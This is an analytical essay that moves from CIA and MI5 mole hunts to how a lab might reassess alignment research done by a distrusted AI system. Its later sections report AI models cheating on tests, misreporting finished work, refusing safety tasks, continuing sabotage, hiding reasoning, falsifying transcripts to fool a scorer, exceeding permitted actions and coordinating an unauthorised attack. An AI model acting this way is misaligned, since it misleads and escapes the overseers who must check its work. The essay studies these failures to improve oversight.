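After an agency finds a traitor, it may start to reject honest sources and loyal officers. This happened at the CIA under James Angleton, who ran its Counterintelligence Staff from 1954 until the agency dismissed him in late 1974. Angleton had known Philby in wartime London and often had lunch with him when Philby was posted to Washington. Philby's betrayal probably made it easier for Angleton to believe that other colleagues were working for Moscow, though nobody can say how much it mattered.

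### Angleton and Golitsyn

Anatoliy Golitsyn, a KGB officer, defected to the CIA in December 1961. He said that the KGB had an agent in the CIA known as "Sasha". He also warned that Moscow would send false defectors to discredit him. *A Fixation on Moles* (Royden, 2011), which draws mainly on classified papers by senior CIA officers, describes how Angleton became convinced that the KGB had high-level moles in the CIA and was using them to plant false agents on the agency. This theory became known as the "Monster Plot".

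The KGB did send false volunteers, so Golitsyn's warning was sensible. But the way Angleton applied it made Golitsyn's claims almost impossible to disprove. Later defectors who agreed with Golitsyn were treated as support for his claims, and so were those who disagreed, because he had predicted that they would.

Angleton was most persuasive in person. In *The Monster Plot* (London Review of Books), Thomas Powers describes the briefing Angleton gave to people such as David Blee, who took over the CIA's Soviet Bloc Division in 1971. The briefing took up a large part of several days, and Angleton used no notes, so his listeners had nothing on paper to check afterwards. *Cunning Passages, Contrived Corridors* (Robarge, 2009) quotes the CIA officer David Atlee Phillips, who recalled that colleagues seldom claimed to understand Angleton's pronouncements fully but "accepted on faith anyway".

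### The detention of Yuri Nosenko

Yuri Nosenko, another KGB officer, first contacted the CIA in Geneva in June 1962. He defected in February 1964, less than three months after the assassination of President John F. Kennedy. He said he had handled the KGB's file on the assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, and that the KGB had never recruited Oswald. Angleton and the leaders of the CIA's Soviet division came to believe that Moscow had sent Nosenko to hide its links with Oswald and to undermine Golitsyn.

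Part of the case against Nosenko was wrong. A memo of 25 March 1964 to the CIA's head of operations described the intelligence he had supplied as "practically nil" and stated that every comparable officer from the Soviet bloc had been better able to provide useful information. Another CIA memo, published by The Black Vault, calls these statements incorrect and adds that only three people in the clandestine service had the background to judge his information, and that nobody had consulted them.

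Ten days after the March memo, the CIA locked Nosenko up. It held him without charge for 1,277 days, much of that time alone in a windowless concrete cell it had built for him. The examiner who gave him his first polygraph test had instructions to tell him he had failed, whatever the result.

The Soviet division ran Nosenko's detention, although Angleton shared its suspicions. John Hart, who reviewed the affair for the CIA in 1976, first planned to leave out the names of the officers involved, because hindsight might make their judgement look unfairly bad. He changed his mind after finding that the agency as a whole had not made the decisions about Nosenko. Hart also warned that he had hardly covered the FBI's part in the case.

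By then the CIA had cleared Nosenko. Bruce Solie of its Office of Security concluded in 1968 that he was a genuine defector, and the agency released him, paid him compensation and employed him as a consultant. Hart and Richards Heuer both agreed with Solie. Heuer was the CIA analyst who devised Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, the method later used to expose the faked fire at Rabta.

The microphones in the American embassy in Moscow are among the best evidence that Nosenko was a genuine defector. Golitsyn had said only that the embassy was bugged, but Nosenko identified particular offices, the location of the microphones in them, and the conversations the KGB had overheard. The State Department tore out walls and found 52 microphones, 47 of which still worked.

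If the KGB was controlling Nosenko, it had given up the ability to listen to many of the embassy's most interesting offices. Golitsyn's defenders can reply that the KGB must have expected to lose the microphones anyway after his warning. But the warning had not persuaded the State Department to start knocking down walls, so the KGB still had a lot to lose.

### The case for Angleton

Tennent Bagley, Nosenko's first CIA handler and later deputy head of the Soviet division, believed until his death in 2014 that Nosenko was a false defector. He had good reasons for suspicion. Nosenko had claimed to be a lieutenant colonel when he was a captain. He had also invented a telegram ordering him back to Moscow, which pushed the CIA into accepting his defection at once. A House committee that re-examined Kennedy's assassination in the late 1970s concluded that Nosenko had lied about Oswald.

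A genuine defector might also lie about his rank to seem more valuable, or invent a recall telegram because he was afraid of being left behind. Some of the later contradictions may have come from long and hostile questioning. Hart told the House committee that Nosenko was genuine, but that he would not rely on Nosenko's testimony about Oswald. This seems right, because a genuine defector can still be a poor witness on some subjects.

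The dispute lasted for decades. *Moles, Defectors, and Deceptions* (Hoffman and Ostermann, 2014) is the record of a conference at which Bagley and Royden spoke on the same panel, along with Edward Epstein, a journalist whose books had brought Angleton's ideas to a wide public.

Some of Epstein's support for Angleton was less independent than it looked. The retired CIA officer Cleveland Cram reviewed the books on the affair in *Of Moles and Molehunters* (1993), published by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence. He noted that Epstein's main sources, as Epstein eventually acknowledged, included Angleton, Bagley and others who shared their views. Another of Angleton's admirers, the writer Robert Moss, claimed that Golitsyn had provided the lead that exposed Philby. When Stansfield Turner, then head of the CIA, asked the Counterintelligence Staff about this, it said the claim was false.

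Cram was not neutral either. He had interviewed Angleton several times for a history of the Counterintelligence Staff and stopped because he no longer trusted Angleton's judgement or truthfulness. He also warned that he could not always cite his sources because they were secret.

Angleton's defenders can fairly say he was right about the general danger. Cram himself described two moles who worked at the CIA while Angleton ran counterintelligence. One was Karl Koecher, a translator who spied for the Czechs and betrayed a highly productive CIA source in the Soviet foreign ministry. The other spied for China. But Angleton's hunt found neither, so it missed real spies as well as accusing innocent people.

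Cram wrote in October 1993 that these were the only two moles known to have penetrated the CIA. The FBI arrested Ames four months later.

### Damaged careers and lost intelligence

The hunt for "Sasha" damaged the careers of several CIA officers. Golitsyn thought the mole's surname began with K, which helped make Peter Karlow, a technical officer, a suspect. Karlow had to resign in 1963. The CIA posted Paul Garbler, its first Moscow station chief, to Trinidad. Congress later passed a law allowing the agency to compensate officers it had wrongly suspected.

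Suspicion also spread to allied services. Clare Petty, a member of Angleton's staff, cast doubt on Leslie James Bennett, a civilian in the Royal Canadian Mounted Police's security service. According to Cram, Angleton could have stopped the inquiry, but instead suggested that the Canadians consult Golitsyn. The service dismissed Bennett in 1972, although he had passed his polygraph tests and there was no substantial evidence against him. The Canadian government eventually exonerated him. Petty later concluded that Angleton himself was either a giant fraud or a KGB agent.

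The effect on intelligence from the Soviet Union is harder to measure. If the CIA assumed that the KGB knew about its operations and was behind most volunteers, it had little reason to pursue new sources. Angleton even doubted Polyakov, the GRU general code-named Top Hat. But a CIA study of the "Monster Plot" did not examine in depth how the Nosenko case had affected human intelligence operations against the Soviet Union, citing lack of time, and the people interviewed for it disagreed about the effect.

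A missed source usually leaves little evidence. If the CIA turns away a genuine Soviet officer, he may never try again, and the agency won't learn what he would have said. Adolf Tolkachev first approached the Moscow station in January 1977, but it put him off for about a year, partly because CIA officers feared a KGB trap. He was unusually persistent and approached the station several times. If he had given up sooner, the CIA would have lost one of its most valuable sources without knowing it.

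By then the agency had begun to correct its earlier suspicion of volunteers. Burton Gerber's 1971 study of false volunteers had helped persuade the Soviet division to take approaches from KGB officers more seriously. This was probably right in general, but the KGB later exploited the division's confidence by sending Zhomov.

In a note to Heuer's *Nosenko*, the editor argues that the CIA also overcorrected in its own hunt for moles. The editor wrote that clearing Nosenko contributed to a permanent rejection of Angleton and eventually to years of reluctance to suspect even Ames. This is plausible, but there were other reasons the CIA missed Ames, including its poor cooperation with the FBI.

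### The suspicion of Roger Hollis

The British had much better reason than the CIA to expect more moles in the early 1960s, because they had already found several, including Philby. Golitsyn spent nearly five months in Britain in 1963 and made a strong impression on Arthur Martin, the MI5 officer who obtained the confessions of Cairncross and Blunt. Martin and a few colleagues came to suspect Roger Hollis, MI5's director general from 1956 to 1965, and his deputy, Graham Mitchell.

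The public learned about the investigation of Hollis in March 1981, when the journalist Chapman Pincher published *Their Trade Is Treachery*. Margaret Thatcher told the House of Commons that certain leads had suggested a Soviet agent at a fairly senior level in British counterintelligence in the last year of the war. Hollis fitted some of these leads, but each could also have referred to Philby or Blunt. MI5 investigated him after he retired, found no incriminating evidence, and concluded that he had not been a Soviet agent.

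The leads were very weak evidence against Hollis because Philby and Blunt could explain them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an investigator initially puts the chance that Hollis was a spy at 1 per cent, and that a lead like these would have a 95 per cent chance of turning up if he was. If nobody knew of any other spy, the investigator might put the chance of such a lead at only 5 per cent if Hollis was innocent. The lead would then raise the probability of his guilt to 16 per cent. But with Philby and Blunt both known to be spies, the lead might have a 90 per cent chance of turning up even if Hollis was innocent, and the probability of his guilt would stay at about 1 per cent.

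A few of the investigators still disagreed, so in July 1974 the government asked Lord Trend, a former cabinet secretary, to review the case. He spent a year reading the files and interviewing many of those involved, including two people who wanted the investigation reopened. He found that the investigation had been thorough and objective, and agreed that Hollis had not been an agent, although nobody could prove this. Harold Wilson, who had been prime minister when Trend began, told the Commons that Hollis's connections at university and elsewhere had given "reasons for anxiety", but that Philby or Blunt could account for the concerns.

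Michel Goleniewski, the Polish intelligence officer whose information had helped to expose Felfe, gave Epstein another argument for Hollis's innocence. He listed the Soviet agents MI5 had caught with his information, and said that they would all have escaped if the KGB had had a mole at the head of the service. This is fairly good evidence, although the KGB might have sacrificed some agents to protect a more valuable one, as it did to protect Felfe. Thatcher also pointed to the expulsion of more than 100 Soviet spies in the early 1970s, but Hollis had retired in 1965, so this is better evidence about MI5 after he left.

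The accusations reached the public through a small group of people who influenced one another. By Cram's account, Angleton hinted to Jonathan Aitken, a member of Parliament, in December 1979 that Blunt was only part of a much larger problem. He then wrote to Aitken, telling him to speak to Martin and to Christopher Phillpotts, another former mole hunter. Aitken passed most of what they said on to Pincher. Peter Wright, a retired MI5 officer who had worked on the same investigations, became Pincher's main source and later repeated the charges in his book *Spycatcher*. Readers who found the same allegation in several books could easily have mistaken the repetition for independent confirmation.

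Roger Hollis still has accusers. FBI Studies (2015) compares his career with Philby's and sets out the argument that he was "Elli", a Soviet agent in British intelligence whom the defector Igor Gouzenko had described in 1945, along with possible objections. A panel reopened the case, and Coldspur's *Roger Hollis in WWII* criticises it for relying on a later book by Pincher, which Coldspur calls "largely spurious". The Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Security* describes a Downing Street note, released in December 2023, on MI5's assessment of a new edition of *Their Trade Is Treachery*. According to the note, the edition added no weight to the case against Hollis.

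On the public evidence, Hollis was probably innocent. But nobody can prove that a man never spied, so his accusers can always ask for another inquiry.

### The wrong man in the Hanssen case

The FBI suspected Brian Kelley, a CIA officer, of Hanssen's crimes. According to CBS News, the case of Felix Bloch, a State Department official suspected of spying for Moscow, seemed to implicate Kelley most. Someone had warned the Russians that Bloch was under investigation. Kelley knew about the case because he had broken it, but it was Hanssen who had warned them.

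The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General thought the FBI's initial suspicion of Kelley was understandable, given what the bureau knew. But the squad became convinced that he was a spy even though a long investigation produced no conclusive evidence. Some of his behaviour was ambiguous, and the investigators believed that an objective, scientific process had identified him. The inspector general found that the squad had "lost a measure of objectivity" and did not properly consider other possibilities.

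Several senior FBI managers had serious doubts about the case against Kelley but often deferred to the investigators. The FBI omitted these doubts from the 70-page report it sent to the Justice Department. It also left out important weaknesses in its evidence, so the prosecutors could not judge the case properly. In the report, the FBI described Kelley as the most damaging spy since Ames and asked whether the department could prosecute him. The prosecutors were still reviewing the case when the FBI identified Hanssen as the spy. The FBI later exonerated Kelley, but CBS News reported that the investigation had nearly destroyed his life.

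The mistake also helped Hanssen, because the FBI was not looking for the mole among its own staff. In the spring of 1999 he found documents from the investigation in the FBI's computer system, and within a day he learned the suspect's name. He decided to warn the Russians about the investigation and "save" the innocent man.

Fear of accusing innocent people also harmed the FBI. After Ames's arrest, some managers wanted random polygraph tests, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they worried about false positives. Hanssen never took a polygraph test in his 25 years at the FBI.

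The leaders' worry was reasonable. Suppose five of an agency's 10,000 employees are spies, and the agency has a test that catches 80 per cent of spies but also fails 5 per cent of honest people. The test would catch four spies and wrongly flag about 500 other employees, so fewer than one in a hundred of those flagged would be guilty. The agency could still use the test to decide whose finances to check, provided it did not treat a failed test as proof.

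### When to discard a source

An agency that doubts a source has to weigh the cost of losing him if he is honest against the cost of relying on him if the opponent controls him. Call these costs C1 and C2, and let p be the probability that he is controlled. Discarding him then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C1, and relying on him has an expected cost of p × C2. The agency should discard him when

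p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

If relying on a controlled source does four times as much harm as losing an honest one, the agency should discard any source who is more than 20 per cent likely to be controlled. That includes a source who is 75 per cent likely to be honest, and the source in the earlier example whose ten correct reports still left a 36 per cent chance that he was controlled. If losing an honest source did four times as much harm as relying on a controlled one, the threshold would be 80 per cent, and the agency should keep both sources.

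Agencies rarely know any of these quantities. The probability depends on how often the opponent sends false sources and how much true information it will give away, and the opponent tries to hide both. C1 includes the value of reports the agency will never receive if it discards the source. C2 depends on what the opponent would use the source for, and the damage is hard to agree on even afterwards, as the argument over the Ames case shows.

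The harm from a wrong judgment also varies from source to source. Losing one of ten good sources on the Soviet army may do little harm, but losing the last one could leave the agency without reliable information on it. A false report about a missile is likely to be more dangerous if planners have no satellite pictures to compare it with. Using the same threshold for trusting every source would therefore lead to bad decisions.

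Officers may also be considering how a decision will affect them personally. A counterintelligence officer who approves a false defector can expect blame when somebody exposes the defector, but may never learn that a defector he turned away was genuine. The officer who recruited the source has the opposite incentive, because losing the source would immediately reflect badly on him.

But an agency can often keep a doubtful source's reports and warn readers about its doubts. Suppose the warning causes readers to ignore some true information, which does 0.3 units of harm if the source is honest, but reduces the harm from a controlled source from 4 units to 1.

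| Decision | Cost if the source is honest | Cost if the source is controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Use his reports without a warning | 0 | 4 |
| Use them with a warning | 0.3 | 1 |
| Discard them | 1 | 0 |

With these figures, a warning is the best choice if the chance that the source is controlled is between about 9 and 41 per cent. Below that range the agency should use his reports normally, and above it, it should discard them. The option of a warning roughly doubles the threshold for discarding a source, from 20 to 41 per cent. The source with ten correct reports would now stay in use, with a warning. This benefit disappears if officers omit the warnings, as they did in the Ames years.

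The agency can also treat a source's claims differently depending on how easily it can check them. The State Department could look for the microphones Nosenko had reported without deciding whether to believe him about Oswald. If it had found nothing, it would have wasted some money on repairs but learned something useful about Nosenko.

Partial trust is harder to apply to an agency's own staff. Thatcher told the Commons there had been good reasons to suspect a few people besides Philby and Blunt, but not enough evidence to charge them. The government made them resign or moved them to jobs without access to secrets. Moving a suspect limits the damage he can do and is less harsh than dismissing him, but it can still ruin an innocent person's career. It also does nothing to stop the real spy if the agency has suspected the wrong person.

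## Reassessing the work of a distrusted AI researcher

A laboratory that loses trust in an AI system can take it off sensitive work within minutes. But by then, other people may have built on the system's research, and the laboratory may have used some of it to train newer systems. The problem is most serious in alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend, because a mistake there can lead a laboratory to trust a system it should not.

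### How much alignment research AI systems do

AI systems can already do some alignment research with little human help. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave teams of AI agents ten known faults to correct in other AI models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the study in August 2026.

Each team consisted of five copies of Claude Opus 4.8, working in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, chose a training method, and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. Another copy of the model checked the code against the rules. A small model was then trained with the method for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on public tests for the fault. The agents could read one another's results and reuse one another's code.

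In Chen and colleagues' results, the best method for each fault closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap between the small model's original score and a perfect one. The agents did worst on sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong, and best on reward hacking, the exploitation of a flaw in a task's scoring. For all ten faults, the best method also improved the score on a test the agents had never seen.

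The study also collected ideas for seven of the faults from 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety, who had up to eight hours each. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison somewhat favored the AI, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The AI score was also the highest of about 150, and the highest score in a large group is usually partly due to luck. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so laboratories have good reason to use the agents even if they are only about as good as the researchers.

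In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data to correct an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the corrected version scored 65 per cent on an audit of its behaviour. The version Anthropic released after full alignment training scored 72 per cent. If a laboratory adopted such a method and later lost trust in Sonnet 5, it would have to assess how the data had affected Opus 4.8, and then everything Opus 4.8 had worked on.

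Outsiders cannot say what share of alignment research AI systems now do. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit evaluator METR tried to measure how much AI speeds up research at the company. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and even the people who saw it were very unsure how to interpret it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

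### Whether AI systems resemble spies

Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, an American military college, argues in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (2026) that intelligence agencies should treat AI systems much as they treat officers with access to secrets. She points out that an AI system that summarises reports has legitimate access and some freedom to decide what matters, and that agencies cannot easily see how it works. She considers Philby the closest comparison, because he helped to interpret information about the Soviet Union.

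In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said that within a couple of years AI co-workers would help the agency's analysts draft their key judgements. If such a system was found to have distorted its work, the company that built it could repair the model, but only the agency could withdraw an estimate or work out which decisions had relied on it. Graves wants agencies to track what each system can read and which reports it influences.

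Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, note that the American government's definition of an insider threat covers harm that people do "wittingly or unwittingly". Under that definition, an agency can treat an AI system as a risk without proving that it meant harm. But the paper goes too far in calling AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from human insiders. A laboratory can copy a model and test it thousands of times, and a model has no bank account or foreign contacts to investigate.

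The comparison with double agents is weakest on motive. Philby, Ames and Hanssen worked for an opponent, and assessors could use that opponent's interests to guess where to look for false reports. A distrusted AI researcher may have no plan and may not be working for an opponent. It may just have a habit of overstating its results. A laboratory that discovers this habit in one project then has to look for it in all the others.

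*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, explains how an AI system's errors could escape notice even if the system did not intend to deceive. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones human reviewers are least likely to catch. AI systems may also make mistakes that people would not, and produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry.

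Suppose a system makes 100 obvious mistakes and 100 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones but only 10 per cent of the subtle ones. Of the 100 mistakes they miss, 90 are subtle. An assessor who found them later might well think somebody had hidden them on purpose.

AI models already misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite company tests on impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29 per cent. These tasks had no honest solution, so the rates in ordinary research are probably much lower.

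There is less evidence of deliberate sabotage. AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests in which three Claude models worked as research assistants in a simulated AI company. None sabotaged the research, though two often refused certain safety tasks. AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* covers a larger round of tests in 2026, with four later Claude models and 297 scenarios. Again, none sabotaged the work of its own accord.

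AISI also gave the models records in which an AI system had already begun to sabotage the research, and let them continue. Claude Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7 per cent of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4 per cent, Opus 4.6 in 3 per cent, and Opus 4.7 never. When the earlier record included reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its reasoning differed from what it showed users in 65 per cent of cases. For Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 the figure was between 5 and 8 per cent.

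If a model sabotaged 1 per cent of such tasks at random, it would have only about a 5 per cent chance of completing 297 of them without sabotaging any. This is evidence against frequent sabotage, but a model that sabotaged one task in a thousand would probably have passed. All the models could also reliably distinguish AISI's scenarios from real work when asked, so they may have behaved better in the tests than they otherwise would.

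### Working out what the system did

An assessor of AI research usually starts with much better records than the CIA had on Ames, and does not have to work out what the AI agents might have overheard. For their 1,601 methods, Chen and colleagues had the code and descriptions that the agents had written before seeing the results.

There can be too many records to read, however, and a search can miss some of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company looked for cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. An AI agent searched about 141,000 transcripts, which are logs of what a model wrote and did, and Anthropic identified three cases. The search missed a relevant set of transcripts, which Anthropic came across in August while collecting records for METR. Anthropic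 then found a fourth case, which dated from January.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, Claude reviewed those, and the company found no other case as serious. A person spending five minutes on each flagged transcript would need about 400 working years to read them all. The first inventory had been too small, as was the FBI's first count of Hanssen's deliveries.

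METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is a rare public attempt to reconstruct what a large group of AI agents did. In July 2026, during a test of security skills at OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had more than 70,000 of the agents' messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts.

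The investigators substantially revised their account on both return visits, as OpenAI supplied more data. They had thought a recurring codename referred to a stage in a project, but on the third visit they learned that it belonged to an agent that had handed out many of the assignments.

The agents had also falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts, apparently to deceive an automated scorer rather than human investigators. The alterations METR found were small tests, but it could not rule out larger ones it had missed. A laboratory can therefore rely fully on its logs only if the system under suspicion could neither edit them nor control what went into them. MI6 faced a similar problem after it lost Volkov, since Philby wrote the report on what had gone wrong.

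### Questioning copies of the system

A laboratory can question an AI system in ways that were not possible with Hanssen. It can show a document to one copy of a model, withhold it from another, and compare their answers. Once a human spy has seen a document, an interrogator cannot find out what the spy would have said without seeing it. The laboratory can also ask the same question a thousand times in different words, each time to a fresh copy that does not know what the earlier copies said.

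Researchers who run teams of AI agents have copied an agent's conversation partway through a task and asked the copy what it was trying to achieve. Some copies admitted to repeatedly submitting nearly identical work in the hope of a lucky score. The researchers found these answers surprisingly useful but warned against relying on them too heavily, since a copy could lie.

A copy may also know very little about the work. In the study by Chen and colleagues, each agent began every attempt in a fresh session, with notes on what it had tried and how well it had scored. A copy questioned months later would have to reconstruct its reasons from the same notes and code as everyone else. If a thousand copies gave the same explanation, they might all be making the same guess, so the laboratory should count them as one witness at most.

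Running the model again can be more informative than questioning it, but a single run may not reproduce the problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a security test in which Claude Mythos 5 went beyond what the testers had allowed in 9 of 43 runs. If the problem occurred at the same rate in new runs, five runs would all look normal about 31 per cent of the time. A laboratory would need 13 runs to bring the chance of missing the problem below 5 per cent.

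None of this is possible if the model is unavailable. METR could not question the main model involved in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI said its own researchers could not either. A laboratory that may need to reassess what a model did should keep the exact version that did the work and the tools it used.

### Copies and related reviewers

The DAT sorted the CIA's sources by how likely Moscow was to have known about each. A laboratory could similarly sort research by how closely the system that produced it is related to the distrusted one. Copies of a model share weights, the numbers learned in training that largely determine its behaviour, so a fault in one copy is probably in all of them. Models trained on the same data, or on the distrusted model's writing, may share the fault too.

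This makes it easy to overrate agreement among AI researchers. Suppose ten studies support the claim that a new model is safe, and each has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million. But if there is a 5 per cent chance that one mistaken assumption makes every study wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is at least 5 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues give a similar example and warn that the people who combine the evidence will be unaware of some shared assumptions.

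Reviewers can share a fault with the system they review. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 did the research, approved the code, and later judged which agents had cheated. A related model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, conducted and scored the behavioural audits of the small models. The cheating review flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4 per cent. In 26 of these cases, the agent had resubmitted the same work hoping for a better score. In others, the agent had imitated the format of a test or tried to mislead the automated reviewer.

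Chen and colleagues did not select any of the 39 as the best method for a fault, which is good evidence that the ordinary kinds of cheating did not produce their main results. But Opus 4.8 both approved the code and reviewed the agents' conduct, and it would probably miss any kind of cheating it does not recognise at both stages, so it is safer to treat the 2.4 per cent as a minimum. Approval by Felfe's immediate superior had the same weakness, because the superior was probably a KGB agent too.

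METR had too many transcripts to read, so it left much of the analysis to AI agents that it described as often unreliable. It used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the experiments under investigation. METR found several altered transcripts that the automated search had missed. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers from its own models, likewise includes Claude's review of that assessment.

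A reviewer model from another company should make fewer of the same mistakes, but it will probably still make some because companies train their models on much of the same public text. Similarity can also help, because once a laboratory understands a fault in one copy of a model, reviewers know what to look for in the work of every other copy. The CIA, by contrast, learned little about its other officers from how Ames had explained away his money. If a result remains in doubt, the laboratory can keep using it with a warning, as an agency can with a doubtful source's reports.

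### Repeating experiments and checking proofs

Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. A physicist can check a textbook by working through its claims, while other readers may trust it because they trust the professors who wrote it. Most judgements mix the two. Carlsmith gives the example of an investigator who believes a suspect's detailed alibi partly because he doubts the suspect could have invented it.

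When a laboratory stops trusting an AI researcher, it loses much of its evidence about how the work was done and has to rely more on checking the outputs. The CIA had difficulty doing this after the Ames case because it could not listen again to a conversation held in Moscow in 1988, but a laboratory can often repeat an experiment. If the result is a formal proof, a program can check each step, whoever wrote it, although a person must still check that the theorem means what the laboratory thinks it means.

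Repeating the work can take little computing time. Retraining the small models for all 1,601 methods, at about half an hour each, would take roughly 800 hours on one processor, plus the time to score them. New tests would also reveal most of the lucky scores. If random error in a test has a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 identical submissions will on average score nearly 4 points too high, and it will usually score lower on a new test.

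But repeating the same test also repeats its weaknesses. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities. Their check of how well a model followed instructions used only 200 examples, so it could miss a drop of 11 points or more. For all ten faults, the best method lowered the model's score on this check, and for five of them the drop was between 9.5 and 12 points, yet all ten methods passed. A reviewer would need a larger test to find out how much of the damage was real.

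Rerunning flawed code reproduces the flaw, so someone has to examine the code and the design of the experiment. To test how well reviewers do this, researchers took nine existing machine-learning projects and made honest versions and versions with a planted flaw that changed the main finding. Each reviewer received a paper and its code, with a 50 per cent chance that they contained a planted flaw. The reviewer had to estimate the probability of a planted flaw and propose five fixes.

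The best AI reviewer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, rated a flawed project as more suspicious than an honest one about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. People with AI help and about two hours did so 68 per cent of the time. The AI reviewer's first proposed fix was right for 42 per cent of the flawed projects, compared with 38 per cent for people. Even with five proposals, both found the right fix only a little over half the time.

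Nine projects is a small sample, and newer models may do better. But the test was easier than a real reassessment in one respect, because planted flaws might be rare in a real one. Real research code contains honest mistakes and odd choices, and most of the reviewers were too suspicious of them. If only one project in a hundred had a planted flaw, the reviewers would spend nearly all their time on innocent oddities.

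A laboratory can estimate how common bad results are by checking a random sample thoroughly. If 60 randomly chosen results all hold up, the share of bad results is probably below 5 per cent, because a higher share would produce a clean sample less than 5 per cent of the time. But if ten of 2,000 results support the laboratory's most important safety decisions, a sample of 60 has only about a 26 per cent chance of including any of them, so the laboratory should check all ten separately.

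### Tracing conclusions and finding omissions

The DAT had to ask military officers which Ames-era reports had mattered to them, whereas a laboratory can search its papers, code and training records for work that came from a distrusted system. In the August study, the agents posted their results and code on a shared forum, and seem to have depended on it. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a single trial, the agents closed 17.1 per cent of the gap on sycophancy instead of 23.3 per cent. An error in an early method could also have spread through the forum, but a reviewer could trace it by following the copied code.

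A search will miss influence that left no copy. An engineer may have dropped a line of research after reading an AI system's summary of it, and later forgotten why. Graves compares this kind of influence with Israel's failure to foresee the attack of October 1973. Israeli intelligence had reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations but gave them too little weight because it assumed that Egypt would not attack until it had air superiority. An AI system could spread a similarly mistaken assumption without misstating any fact.

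The laboratory may also have trained a new model on data that the distrusted system designed. Withdrawing the paper about the data would not change the new model, just as recalling a report did not change what its readers believed. Unlike the CIA, the laboratory can go back to a version of the new model that it saved before the training and start again from there. It would lose the later improvements and would still have to examine what the new model had already produced.

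Omissions are probably hardest to find in what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, where people cannot rely mainly on experiments or proofs and have to think a question through. Philosophy is his main example, but parts of alignment research are like this too. An AI system might correctly list ways in which a safety argument could fail but leave out an important one. Reviewers of Montes's papers could at least go back to the reports she had not cited, but nobody has a complete list of the possible objections to an argument.

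A laboratory can ask the same question of unrelated models, and of people who have not seen the distrusted system's answer, and look for points that only the distrusted system left out. It can also change what the question is about and compare the system's answers. Suppose, hypothetically, that a model mentions a certain danger in 60 of 100 answers about another company's system but in only 5 of 100 about its own planned successor. Chance would be very unlikely to produce this difference, so the laboratory would have good reason to review what the model had written about its successors, even without knowing the cause. In related work, AISI varied whether the research in its scenarios threatened the continued operation of the model under test.

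A laboratory has even less to review when an AI system advised against a project and nobody did it. There is no result to recheck, so the laboratory can only decide whether to do the project now. Bowkis and colleagues count choosing research directions among the tasks that people judge badly. In most fields, later work exposes mistakes in these choices. In alignment research, the first clear sign of a mistake may be a dangerous system already in use, and a laboratory might not have the 20 months that the DAT took.

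### Substitutes for defectors and archives

Investigators identified Hanssen from Russian material, and researchers later used Soviet archives to correct parts of Philby's story. If an AI system was not working for an opposing service, assessors will have no defectors or foreign files to draw on. The closest thing to a handler's instructions may be its training record, which shows which behaviour was rewarded. If the training rewarded high test scores, for example, an assessor could start with work in which cheating would have raised a score.

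Interpretability tools, which examine what happens inside a model, could provide evidence that does not depend on the model's own account. Graves describes an Anthropic tool that translates a model's internal numerical patterns into ordinary language. The translations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview had recognised tests more often than their answers indicated. In another case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the translation suggested that it was considering how to avoid detection. A reviewer who read only the model's answers might have missed this.

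A laboratory that has kept both the model and a transcript can run the text through the model again and study its internal activity from months earlier. This is probably the nearest equivalent to opening an archive, but researchers still can't read most of that activity. Graves calls the translation partial, and a reviewer may not be able to tell a mistranslation from a discovery.

Reviewers could use the translations as the CIA used Zaporozhsky's information, which was most valuable when it was specific enough to check. If a translation mentions a shortcut in a particular experiment, reviewers can look for it. A vague sign that the model was hiding something would help them much less. Carlsmith thinks that sufficiently strong tools could give a laboratory good evidence that a system was trying its best, even on work that people could not evaluate directly. He warns, however, that a system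 able to manipulate its own internal states might mislead such tools.

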